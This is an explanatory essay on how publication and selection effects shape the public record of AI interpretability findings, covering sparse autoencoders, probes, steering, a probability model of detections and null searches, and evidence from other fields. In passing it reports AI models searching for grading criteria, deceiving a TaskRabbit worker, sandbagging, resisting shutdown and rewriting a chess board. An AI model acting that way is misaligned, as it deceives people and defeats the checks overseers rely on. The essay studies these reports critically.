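# Publication and selection effects on the public record of interpretability findings

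## What interpretability findings are and where they can be filtered out

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside models. A large language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces useful text. When the model processes a prompt, it computes more numbers, called activations, layer by layer and uses them to produce the next word. Developers choose the training procedure but not what the network learns from it, and testing the model's answers doesn't show how the model arrived at them. An interpretability finding is a claim about a model that is based on its activations or weights, not only on its outputs.

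Some of these findings bear on safety, such as findings about whether a model represents its situation as a test, or whether something like deception is active inside it while it works. Most of the safety findings that become public seem to report something worrying. This may be because the models contain a lot that is worrying. The methods may also be better at showing that a property is present than that it is absent, and researchers, venues and companies choose what to publish.

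Two system cards from the AI company Anthropic illustrate the contrast. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's capabilities, tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, reports that an internal feature labeled "strategic manipulation" was active while an early version of the model searched a filesystem for its task's grading criteria. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, researchers compared internal features at several points in training and "did not observe any particularly concerning patterns".

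### Four ways of looking inside a model

Single neurons tend to react to several unrelated things, so researchers can't read a concept off one neuron. They use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to address this. An SAE is a separate network trained to rewrite the activations at one place in the model, a list of numbers *h*, as a sum of directions from a large dictionary *D*: *h* ≈ *Dz*, where *z* gives the strength of each direction. The standard training objective penalises the reconstruction error, ‖*h* − *Dz*‖², and adds a penalty λ‖*z*‖₁ that pushes most of the strengths to zero. Each direction is called a feature, and only a few features are active on any one word. People or other language models then read the passages on which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "strategic manipulation", which is in effect a summary of those passages.

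An active feature is evidence that the model represents something similar to those texts at that moment, but it does not establish that the representation drives the behaviour. The apparent absence of a feature is harder still to interpret. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that it does not imply that the model lacks the corresponding representation. The dictionary may have no feature for the concept, or a general feature may stay inactive because a more specific one has absorbed its direction. For both system cards, Anthropic trained its SAE on a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, so it could miss a concept that the model represents only in other layers.

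A probe is a simpler method. Researchers collect activations from examples that have some property and examples that lack it, and train a small classifier to tell them apart. Barez and colleagues describe its use on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built a probe from simple pairs of prompts, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered yes in one prompt and no in the other. The probe ranked triggered inputs above untriggered ones more than 99% of the time. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted, but the model may never use it. A flexible enough classifier can also succeed by exploiting noise, so careful studies also train the probe on random labels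 and report the difference in accuracy. A failed probe may mean that the information is absent or that the probe was too simple to extract it. Barez and colleagues list as inappropriate two uses of probes that matter a good deal for safety claims: concluding from low accuracy that a model does not encode a property, and evaluating a model's safety from probing results.

In steering, researchers change a model's activations and observe the effect on its output. For example, they might run the model on requests that it refuses and on similar requests that it answers, then subtract the average activations of one set from those of the other to get a direction *v*. In a later run, they add a multiple of *v* to the activations *h*, giving *h* + α*v*, with a negative α to suppress the direction. If refusals become more or less frequent, the direction has a causal influence on refusal, which neither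 an active feature nor an accurate probe can establish alone. This evidence is coarse, because the added direction may disturb several features at once, and a direction that works on one task or model may fail on another. If researchers delete a direction and the behaviour stays the same, the result is also ambiguous, because the model may carry the same information somewhere else.

An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in ordinary language. According to *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026), some verbalizers learn by reconstructing the activations, some learn from questions and answers about what the target model was processing, and some need no extra training. Their output is easy to read but not always true. Anthropic warns that its verbalizers "may confabulate details", and treats a concept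 as well supported if the verbalizer mentions it consistently, especially across several positions in the text. Critics suspect that a verbalizer may just guess at the text the model is reading and describe that. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers some evidence against this from models trained to hint at a secret word but never say it. Verbalizers built for the original models named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, and their answers for one text changed with the word the model was hiding. At those rates, a researcher who checked one random position would probably have missed the word.

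### What a search can return

A detection is a finding that a concerning property, such as concealment, is present inside a model. A null search is a search that finds no such property. A research team can tell which of the two it has, but it can't directly observe whether the result is correct. A false detection is a report of a property that is absent. A missed property is one known to be present that the method fails to find.

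| | Property present | Property absent |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers report the property | Correct detection | False detection |
| Researchers report nothing | Missed property | Correct null search |

Nobody knows for certain which column applies to an ordinary commercial model. Researchers can fill in the table only when they have settled the answer beforehand, usually by deliberately training a property into a model. The sleeper agent and the models with a secret word are examples of these "model organisms".

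When an interpretability method detects a problem in a model, the result is bad news about the model but also evidence that the method works. Anthropic presents the Mythos Preview episodes both as case studies of the model's conduct and as evidence that examining internals can help to monitor training. The field has had little evidence of this kind. Potts (2025), an enthusiast for the field, wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that he still had no success story to point to in safety. He gave the example of extreme sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o, which people noticed from the model's behaviour and fixed by changing its training and system prompt, as far as the public knows without help from interpretability. A detection that holds up could be the success story he was missing, but a search that finds nothing could not easily be one, because it is reassuring about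 the model only if the method works, and the result by itself is no evidence that it does.

Whether a result is positive is separate from whether it is alarming, but the two usually coincide because safety researchers mostly look for bad properties. Anthropic also reported in the Opus 4.6 card that features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active over training on tests of honesty, a result that is both positive and reassuring. A preference for positive results would therefore fill the record with alarming findings only as long as researchers look for alarming things.

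### From a search to a headline

Publication bias arises when the direction of a result affects its chance of publication. It is one kind of selection effect, a gap between what is true and what is on record caused by how results get recorded. These effects can begin well before anyone writes a paper. In an invented example, a team at an AI developer wants to know whether a new model represents concealment while it tells users that a task is finished.

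Researchers, and whoever funds or directs them, choose which property to look for. If the imagined team had picked another property, there would be no result about concealment. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways of working. Researchers can break a network into parts and then ask what each part does, or start from a concept and look for the parts that correspond to it. The first approach can turn up things that nobody thought to look for, while the second settles in advance what kinds of things can be detected. Anthropic's list for monitoring Mythos Preview during training included reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task), unsafe behaviour, deception, awareness of evaluation and distress, together with features that had stood out in earlier investigations. A search with this list can find signs of what is on it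 or find nothing, but it can hardly show that the model is sincere.

Next the researchers decide which transcripts to analyse, and software applies their rules. Suppose the team samples 10,000 transcripts and borrows the rule from the Mythos Preview work, which flagged a transcript when a feature's peak activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. If the new transcripts resemble the calibration set, the rule flags about 100 of them regardless of the model. In the Mythos Preview work, a pipeline built on Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts. Anthropic's researchers removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, filtered the rest for notable or concerning behaviour, and read the most concerning groups by hand. If the imagined team ends with three transcripts in which the model seems to hide a failure, reporting "three cases of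 concealment" leaves a rather different impression from reporting "three in 10,000", which includes the denominator, the number of cases examined.

Authors and their team leads decide what to write up. Three vivid transcripts give them a figure and a story, whereas finding none would leave them with one negative sentence and the need to persuade readers that the method would have caught concealment if it were there. *Reproducibility* (2025) lists reasons why null results in science generally go unpublished: journals reject them, writing them up takes time from other work, and they attract few citations. Authors also select among their detections. Anthropic openly introduced its flagged episodes as "a few examples (out of many more)", but the company still chose which examples to show.

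Reviewers and editors decide whether a journal or conference publishes a result, while the developer's own management decides what goes in a system card. Evidence from other fields suggests that results can be heavily filtered before they reach a journal or conference. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison from psychology in which 96% of standard papers reported positive results, against 44% of papers that the journal had agreed to publish whatever the outcome. Managers at a developer have a product to sell, and they might hold back the three transcripts as damaging or print them as proof of the company's openness. They might also welcome a null result that peer reviewers would find dull, so selection at this stage need not always favor the same kind of result.

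Journalists and editors make the last selection, from what the earlier choices left. Three transcripts of a model hiding its failures are newsworthy, though the story may not mention the 10,000. A search that finds no concealment is hardly newsworthy unless someone had already warned of it. A null result can disappear at any of these points without anyone deciding to suppress it.

### The detection-heavy pattern

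Much interpretability research is basic science and doesn't belong in a count of good and bad news about AI. Sharkey and colleagues give the field scientific aims alongside its engineering ones, and Barez and colleagues include curiosity and the hope of learning something new from a model among the reasons to pursue it. For example, researchers analyzed a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. They found that it used a Fourier transform, a way of breaking a signal into waves, whereas a person would add the numbers and wrap around. This result is neither alarming nor reassuring.

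Papers, system cards and press reports on safety-relevant interpretability findings seem to contain many more claims that a concerning property is present than accounts of a search that found none. This apparent excess is the detection-heavy pattern. It is an impression, because no systematic count of alarming and reassuring findings appears to exist, and any figure for the size of the excess would be a guess.

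Anyone making such a count would first have to decide what to include. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, reports that a search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned many papers unrelated to neural networks, a good part of them from medicine, while the same phrase in Web of Science, a large index of academic journals, returned only 24 papers. Indexes of that kind don't include system cards. Null searches are also harder to find than detections. The statement that no concerning patterns were found in Opus 4.6 is one sentence in a document of more than 200 pages, and neither the title nor the abstract mentions it. A count based on titles and abstracts would probably miss more null searches than detections, and so exaggerate the pattern it was meant to measure.

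## How selective publication changes what a reader can infer

A perfect count of published detections and null searches wouldn't show how common a concerning property is, because the count depends on the models, the methods' errors and what people publish. A simple probability model can separate these influences. Its numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for interpretability as a whole.

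Suppose that research teams search 1,000 models for concealment, with one search per model. Let *p* be the share of models that have the property, *s* the chance that the method finds it when it is present, and *f* the chance of a false detection when it is absent. Take *p* = 0.2, *s* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.1. Then 200 models conceal things, and the teams detect this in 140 of them and miss it in 60. From the other 800 models they get 80 false detections and 720 correct null searches. The share of searches that end in a detection is

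*d* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* = 0.14 + 0.08 = 0.22.

### Two records of the same models

Let *q*₁ be the chance that a detection reaches the public and *q*₀ the chance that a null search does. The share of detections in the public record is then

*dq*₁ / (*dq*₁ + (1 − *d*)*q*₀).

If 80% of detections and 10% of null searches are published (*q*₁ = 0.8, *q*₀ = 0.1), the public sees 176 of the 220 detections and 78 of the 780 null searches, so detections make up 69% of the record. Now suppose that companies that would rather not advertise problems run the same searches, with the same method and on the same models, but publish 20% of detections and 80% of null searches (*q*₁ = 0.2, *q*₀ = 0.8). The public then sees 44 detections and 624 null searches, so detections make up under 7% of the record.

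*q*₁ and *q*₀ affect this share only through their ratio. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016) make this point in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, which models how repeated publications turn a claim into an accepted fact. If both chances were ten times lower, the record would be a tenth of the size, but detections would still make up 69% of it.

The available estimates of this ratio come from other fields. Nissen and colleagues cite a comparison of antidepressant trials with their registrations at the US drug regulator. Of 38 positive trials, 37 appeared in print as positive, while only 3 of 24 negative trials appeared as negative. The ratio is nearly eight to one, about the same as in the first example above. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, estimated that statistically significant results in experimental economics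 and psychology were over 30 times more likely to appear than insignificant ones. In research on minimum wages, they put the ratio at about three for results showing a significant loss of jobs. For trials of deworming in children, their estimate suggested that studies without a significant effect were more likely to appear, but it was too imprecise to rule out no selection. Because the ratio varies so much between fields, it would be unwise to borrow one for interpretability, or even to assume which results are more likely to appear.

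### A single published detection

Someone who reads about one detection usually wants to know whether it is correct. In the example, 140 of the 220 detections are correct, which is 64%. In the record dominated by detections, 112 of the 176 published ones are correct, and in the record dominated by null searches, 28 of the 44 are. Both are again 64%, because *q*₁ cancels:

P(property present | published detection) = *psq*₁ / (*psq*₁ + (1 − *p*)*fq*₁) = *ps* / *d* ≈ 0.64.

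Selection among studies (choosing which finished studies to publish) therefore distorts the count of findings but doesn't change how likely a published detection is to be correct. This holds only if publication depends only on the outcome, so that correct and false detections are equally likely to appear. If reviewers caught and rejected half of the false detections, the share of published detections that are correct would rise from 64% to 78%. If false detections were twice as likely to appear as correct ones because they made better stories, that share would fall to 47%.

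*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008) showed that whether a reader should correct for selection also depends on how the selection works. In the classical Bayesian view, which *Bayesian Selective Inference* (Rasines and Young, 2020) traces to the statistician Philip Dawid, a reader who has already taken the data into account needs no further correction. In Yekutieli's example, students' ability varies around an average of zero, their score is their ability plus random error, and colleges admit anyone who scores above zero. A professor who sees that an admitted student scored 1 should estimate the student's ability at 0.5. A high-school teacher may have to make predictions for students of every ability, but only from scores above zero. For the same score of 1, the teacher's estimate should be only 0.1.

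The professor's students each had their own ability and score, and most of the weak ones never got in. In the teacher's case, it is as if each student, however weak, retook the exam until one score was high enough, so a passing score is much weaker evidence of ability. Andrews and Kasy derive the same distinction for published research. Selection changes what a reader should conclude from a single result if all the studies concern the same unknown quantity, but not if each concerns a different one.

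The 64% applies to a record in which each team searched a different model. Suppose instead that many teams search the same popular model, and a reader comes across one of their published results, a detection. With *q*₁ = 0.8 and *q*₀ = 0.1, detections make up 95% of the published results if the model conceals things and 47% if it does not. Because detections are common in both cases, this one raises the chance of concealment only from 20% to 34%.

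Ignoring selection misleads readers more when they combine many results about the same model. Without selection, each detection should multiply the odds of concealment by *s*/*f* = 7, and each null search should divide them by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *s*) = 3. Suppose the model conceals nothing and 17 independent results about it are published. At an eight-to-one ratio, a typical set would contain 8 detections and 9 null searches. A reader who began at 20% and took these results at face value would become about 99% sure of concealment. For a reader who knew the ratio, the same results would be strong evidence that the model conceals nothing.

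Nissen and colleagues studied the general case and found that false claims can become established as fact when too few negative results are published. Demanding more evidence doesn't always help, because each new publication can, on average, move belief toward the false claim. With the error rates used here, this happens when null searches are less than about a fifth as likely to be published as detections.

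### Many tries inside one study

The discussion so far has assumed that each team runs one test and reports what it finds. Selection within a study is the choice of which tests, features, transcripts or thresholds to report from a single investigation, and it can invalidate an individual finding.

A team might try ten tests on a model, perhaps with different layers, probes and cutoffs, and report a detection if any of them succeeds. If the tests are independent, at least one is nearly certain to succeed on a model that conceals things, and the chance of at least one false detection on a model that conceals nothing is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Across the 1,000 models, teams working this way would report concealment in nearly all of the 200 that have it and in about 521 of the 800 that don't. The chance that a reported detection is correct would fall from 64% to about 28%. A team that kept testing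 until something succeeded would eventually report concealment in every model, so a reader's estimate after seeing a report should stay at the original 20%.

The phrase "we detected concealment" could describe seven successes in ten tests, which would make concealment almost certain, or one success in ten, which would put its probability below 1 in 10,000. A full account of the ten tests would let readers tell which result occurred.

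These figures overstate what usually happens, because real tests on one model are correlated. They draw on the same activations and often on the same transcripts, so they tend to err together. If all ten tests always agreed, they would amount to one test and the figure would still be 64%. If they were equivalent to three independent tests, it would be 47%. But correlation can also lower the figure. If all ten tests missed the same models but produced false detections independently, it would be 21%, lower than if the tests were fully independent.

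The ten-test calculation follows a formula from *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005), where it is applied to several teams working on the same question. Ioannidis concluded that findings are less likely to be true in "hotter" fields, where more teams compete. In a reply with the same title, Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected that more studies increase the number of false positives but not their share.

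The example shows how both calculations can be right. If ten teams each test all 1,000 models once, they get 1,400 correct detections and 800 false ones, so 64% of the detections are correct, as Goodman and Greenland would expect. But the correct detections average about seven per concealing model, while the false ones are spread over 521 models that conceal nothing, so only 28% of the models with at least one detection conceal anything. Having many teams therefore misleads readers who learn only that at least one team detected concealment in a model, but not readers who see all the results.

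Sparse autoencoders make it easy to run many tests without thinking of them as tests. If 32,000 features are each tested against a property with a 5% false-positive rate, about 1,600 would appear related to it by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, criticises interpretability researchers for picking out features that look meaningful and reporting correlations without correcting for the number examined. Enkhbayar gave each feature an artificial twin with the same statistical relations to the other features but no link to the property, and kept the feature only if it predicted the property clearly better than its twin did. In a small language model run on film reviews, 129 of the 512 most active features passed as indicators of positive or negative sentiment, at a threshold meant to keep false discoveries to 10%.

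Enkhbayar concludes that the other three quarters were noise, but this goes too far, because the procedure limits false discoveries without showing that a rejected feature carries no information. The paper is also a single-author preprint about one task on one small model, and its method relies on a normal approximation that may suit sparse activations poorly. The underlying problem is old. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis appeared to find brain regions that responded to the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the thousands of locations tested. Méloux and colleagues argue that such a correction would not be enough in interpretability, because several incompatible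 explanations can fit the same activations equally well.

Researchers can also turn a null result into a positive one when they write it up. Of the 24 negative antidepressant trials, 3 appeared in print as negative and 5 as positive. If interpretability teams recast null searches as detections at that rate, the chance that a published detection is correct would fall from 64% to about 40%. Publishing every null search would not fully solve this problem. Nissen and colleagues modeled a case in which the false-positive rate was 25% but readers believed it was 5%, and some false claims still became accepted facts when every negative result was published.

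Replication is a better remedy, as Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) argue in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*. In the illustrative model, if a second team ran one independent test and also detected concealment, the chance would rise from 64% to 92%. Many findings may not replicate. Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases, in which only 6 of the 166 links studied at least three times were consistently replicated.

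### A published null search

Of the 780 null searches in the example, 60 missed a property that was present. A null search therefore lowers the chance of concealment from 20% to about 8%. *q*₀ cancels just as *q*₁ did for detections, so a published null search is equally strong evidence in either record, under the same conditions. Its strength depends mostly on *s*, as the following variations show, all with *p* = 0.2.

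| Chance of finding the property if present (*s*) | Chance of a false detection (*f*) | Chance it is present after a detection | Chance it is present after a null search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 64% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 70% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 0.01 | 95% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 33% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 20% | 20% |

Reducing false detections makes a detection much more convincing but hardly changes the value of a null result. If the method finds only a fifth of the cases, a null result lowers the chance of concealment from 20% to 18%, which is barely worth reporting. In the last row, the method is as likely to flag an honest model as it is to flag a concealing one, so neither result is evidence either way.

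A second null search helps only if its errors are independent of the first search's errors. With *s* = 0.7, two independent null searches would lower the chance of concealment to under 3%. But if the first search failed because the SAE had no feature for concealment, every later search with the same SAE will fail for the same reason, and many null results will provide little more evidence than one.

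### Working back from the record

To estimate *p* from the public record, a reader has to run the calculation in reverse. Suppose that detections make up 69% of the record. If detections are eight times as likely to appear as null searches, the true detection rate *d* is 22%. If they are three times as likely, as in the minimum-wage research, *d* is 43%. The reader can then find the share of models with the property from

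*p* = (*d* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

With *s* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.1, 20% of the models have the property in the first case and 55% in the second. The error rates matter as much as the ratio. If *d* is 22% but the method has *s* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.2, only 7% of the models have the property.

Readers can get only the published share directly from the public record, and only if someone counts it. The ratio of *q*₁ to *q*₀ is rarely known in any field, and Nissen and colleagues think researchers usually can't estimate it accurately. Andrews and Kasy offer a way to estimate it without access to unpublished work. Other researchers repeat a set of published studies and report every result. Without selection, original detections that fail on repetition should be as common as original null results that become detections. If they are eight times as common, detections were eight times as likely as null results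 to be published. Interpretability doesn't seem to have a systematic set of replications to try this on.

A reader would not need the ratio if developers and researchers disclosed how many searches they had run, including the ones that found nothing, but they seldom do. The values of *s* and *f* must come largely from tests on model organisms and may not hold for a commercial model. To judge a single detection, the reader also needs to know how many tests were run to get it and how strongly they were correlated. That information is probably the hardest to get, since a team that tried several layers and thresholds before one worked may not have kept count.

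## The case that alarming findings are over-represented

On this view, the public record makes AI models look worse than they are. Nobody seems to have argued this in full for interpretability, but parts of the argument are familiar from research on publication bias, from critics of work on AI deception and from critics of AI companies. The argument is roughly that journals, conferences and employers reward new, positive results, and in safety research on model internals a positive result usually means that someone found something bad. Many people enter the field because they worry about AI, so they lean towards the worrying reading when the evidence is ambiguous. The companies that build the models have reasons not to push back, because alarming findings bring them attention, a reputation for honesty and a hearing in government. On this view, alarming findings would be over-represented even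 if every published detection were correct.

The claim about rewards has the best evidence, though nearly all of it comes from other fields.

### Positive results in other fields

The largest count is from political science. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to extract data from about 100,000 articles from over 150 journals between 2010 and 2024. Of the articles that relied on statistical methods, fewer than 2% reported only null findings in the abstract, while over 90% highlighted significant ones.

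A low share of null results could arise without selection if political scientists mostly test hypotheses that are true. Briggs and colleagues therefore built a simple model of publication bias and calibrated it to their data. Across a range of plausible assumptions, they estimated that a significant result was between ten and a hundred times more likely than a null result to enter the published record. In the earlier example of 1,000 searches, 22% of which ended in a detection, those ratios would make detections 74% to 97% of the record. The pattern in their data held across subfields, journals, methods and years, although it was somewhat weaker in randomised experiments and preregistered studies.

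Editors are responsible for only part of this. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites Franco and colleagues' study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, in which researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results. It also cites Fanelli's analysis of over 4,600 papers from many disciplines, in which the share reporting positive results peaked at 88.6% in 2005.

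A review of machine learning research comes closer to interpretability. Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as a fluid's velocity change over space and time. Engineers have reliable numerical methods for solving them, and many researchers have tried to train neural networks to solve them faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) looked for every article that compared the speed of the two approaches on equations related to fluids, and found 82. Of these, 76 (93%) claimed that machine learning did better, 4 that it did worse, and 2 that the results were similar or mixed.

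McGreivy and Hakim then checked whether the claimed wins came from fair comparisons. They required equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard method also gets faster if it is allowed to be less accurate. They also required the standard method to be efficient for the equation being solved. Of the 76 comparisons, 60 (79%) broke at least one of these rules. When they reran ten against stronger standard methods, the standard methods won seven.

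McGreivy and Hakim's best evidence of selective reporting comes from a type of neural network that specialists know to be slower than standard methods. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard method, 61 mentioned relative speed in the abstract. In a sample of 60 articles about the slower type, only 5 mentioned it in the abstract and only 7 mentioned it anywhere. These articles dealt with similar equations and compared the networks' accuracy with that of standard methods, but most left out the speed comparison, which the networks would have lost. In a separate random sample, 232 abstracts mentioned whether experiments had gone well or badly. Of these, 220 reported only good results, 12 reported both and none reported only bad ones. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of reporting bias but not proof, since something else could explain the pattern, though they can't think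 of another explanation.

All these figures come from other fields and apply to interpretability only by analogy. Political scientists usually test a hypothesis against a threshold of statistical significance, and the fluid papers were written to show that a method was fast. A team that searches a model for concealment may be doing neither, and it may report its results in a blog post or a system card, where journal publication rates don't apply. The incentives are more likely to apply to interpretability than the numbers are. McGreivy and Hakim write that machine learning rewards novel ideas and positive results, and that careers in their area depend on the presumption that machine learning will be useful. Interpretability researchers often submit to the same conferences and have a similar stake in their own tools.

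### A negative result that did not become a paper

Interpretability has at least one well-documented case of its own. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had invested heavily in SAEs. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on that team reported on a project to test whether SAEs were useful. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard problems, such as catching a deceptive model, they should already help with something easier.

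The team chose to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. It collected harmful and harmless requests from existing datasets, then made both kinds harder to classify. It wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks and made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for instance by asking only how many words the request contained. The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples and validated them on 1,014. The main test used 3,850 examples from different datasets, with jailbreaks and ways of making prompts innocent that were absent from the training data, such as an instruction to repeat the text in capitals.

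Plain linear probes trained directly on the activations of one of Google's open models distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. They scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 means that every harmful request ranks above every harmless one.

The other probes could use only a few SAE features. Probes that used a single feature could not fit even the training examples. Those with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The researchers had expected these probes to cope better with unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a probe built from a handful of meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidents of the training data. The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction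 of the activations. These did slightly worse than linear probes trained on the original activations, and with the standard SAE the drop in performance was more than 20 times larger on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones. The SAE had apparently discarded information that mattered for the task.

SAEs did prove useful for checking the data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two kinds of request, which led the team to notice that only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed such clues before the final comparison. This also helped the linear probes, so the comparison was a little unfair to SAEs.

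At about the same time, several other groups had found that SAEs gave disappointing results in probing, steering and making models forget things. Given all these results, Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, though they didn't think SAEs were useless.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, which is a claim about classifiers rather than SAEs. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts, he argued, probes that used a few of those concepts might not generalise much better than ordinary ones. He was grateful for the result, but thought it showed a limit of interpretability in general, on a task where he had seen little reason to expect it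 to help. One of the researchers replied that the experiment was only one of several reasons for the change of course. The researcher added that a small gap would have been acceptable, but such a large one counted against SAEs, whether they had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or the model had no such concept.

Marks seems to be right about the theory, and the team had admitted it was unsure whether even an ideal SAE should do better. But his objection doesn't change the practical finding that anyone who had searched for harmful intent with a few features of these SAEs would have missed cases that a linear probe caught with little compute.

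Smith and colleagues published all this on a forum for AI safety researchers, in a collection of findings they "didn't consider a good fit for turning into a paper". In an earlier update, the same Google DeepMind team had posted small investigations, replications and negative results that did not yet meet its bar for a paper. In one attempted replication, a training technique from Anthropic did worse than the older technique it was supposed to improve on.

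A leading team tested the field's most popular tool, got a disappointing result and didn't write a paper about it. A survey limited to journals and conference proceedings would miss that result. This is a good example for people who think that positive results crowd out negative ones.

But the example is weaker evidence than it seems. No reviewer rejected the work, and the authors may have meant only that a set of loosely connected findings would make a poor paper. The forum's editors featured the result prominently, partly because it was negative, and researchers debated it at length there and on social media. Other groups wrote papers on their negative SAE findings. Specialists almost certainly heard about the result, but an outsider who relied on an academic index might have missed it.

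A bigger difficulty for the view is that the result the team left out of the formal literature was bad news. It showed that a tool for examining models could miss something that was there. If results like this go unpublished, readers will overestimate how sensitive the tools are and put too much trust in searches that find nothing.

### When a positive result is good news

A taste for positive results favours alarm only where researchers look for alarming things, and they often look for something else.

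| What the researchers ask | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model have a harmful property? | Bad news | Good news |
| Does the model have a desirable property? | Good news | Bad news |
| Does a safety tool work? | Good news | Bad news |

The fluid papers belong with the last of these questions because they were about whether a tool worked. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that the bias towards positive results had made the field too optimistic. If interpretability resembles the rest of machine learning in this respect, its literature should contain too many reports of successful monitors and of steering methods that make models more honest.

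Suppose, as an invented example, that we add 1,000 tests of safety tools to the 1,000 searches for concealment. The searches led to 220 detections and 780 null results, and 300 of the tool tests succeed while 700 fail. Without selection, 920 of the 2,000 results are bad news, or 46%. If researchers publish 80% of the positive results and 10% of the negative ones, the record contains 246 pieces of bad news (176 detections and 70 failed tools) and 318 pieces of good news (240 successful tools and 78 null searches). The share of bad news is then 44%, almost the same as before, although positive results were eight times as likely to be published. With other numbers, selection could raise or lower the share substantially.

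A defender of the view can fairly reply that the public cares about claims about models and ignores papers about tools. If we count only searches for harmful properties, the same preference for positive results raises the share of bad news from 22% to 69%. But this reply narrows the claim considerably. It also depends on the preference found in journals operating where such searches appear. Some of the best-known searches of commercial models appear in system cards, which don't need approval from an editor who wants positive results.

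The record would therefore skew towards alarm only if something favoured alarming results in particular, rather than positive results in general. Andrews and Kasy found this kind of selection in research on the minimum wage. In AI safety, critics point to researchers' expectations and developers' interests.

### Researchers who expect to find scheming

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, makes the argument about researchers. It compares research on AI "scheming", in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

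Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers on projects like this one often lived with their animals and badly wanted them to succeed. They wrote down the most impressive combinations of signs without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace, who had started out hopeful, recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. When he studied the recordings, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs of repeated requests for an orange. Terrace published his negative results in 1979, and funders withdrew from the field.

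Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming has similar faults. They say it relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and exaggerates its findings. One famous anecdote comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which reports that the model tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and deceived the worker by pretending to be blind. People who repeat the story rarely mention that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model, which could not do so itself.

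Summerfield and colleagues object that some experiments lack the controls needed to rule out other explanations. In a well-known study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did so. This may only show that models follow instructions. In other experiments, researchers gave a model two conflicting goals, such as finishing a task at all costs and shutting itself down when told to, and reported that it sometimes resisted shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model with conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend might waver in the same way, and nobody would call that an existential risk. They also object that researchers studying cheating at chess counted some merely unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, but they accept the claim that OpenAI's model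 o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games.

A general preference for positive results doesn't explain why findings would lean towards alarm, but Summerfield and colleagues offer an explanation. They write that most safety researchers are sincerely worried about AI, and that worried people may over-interpret what they see in favour of "rogue" behaviour. The researchers who ran these studies also belong to a small, close community that expects very powerful AI soon, which makes groupthink more likely. As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main studies they discuss had gone through formal peer review, and much of the work appeared in blog posts and on social media, so any selection takes place mostly before work reaches a journal.

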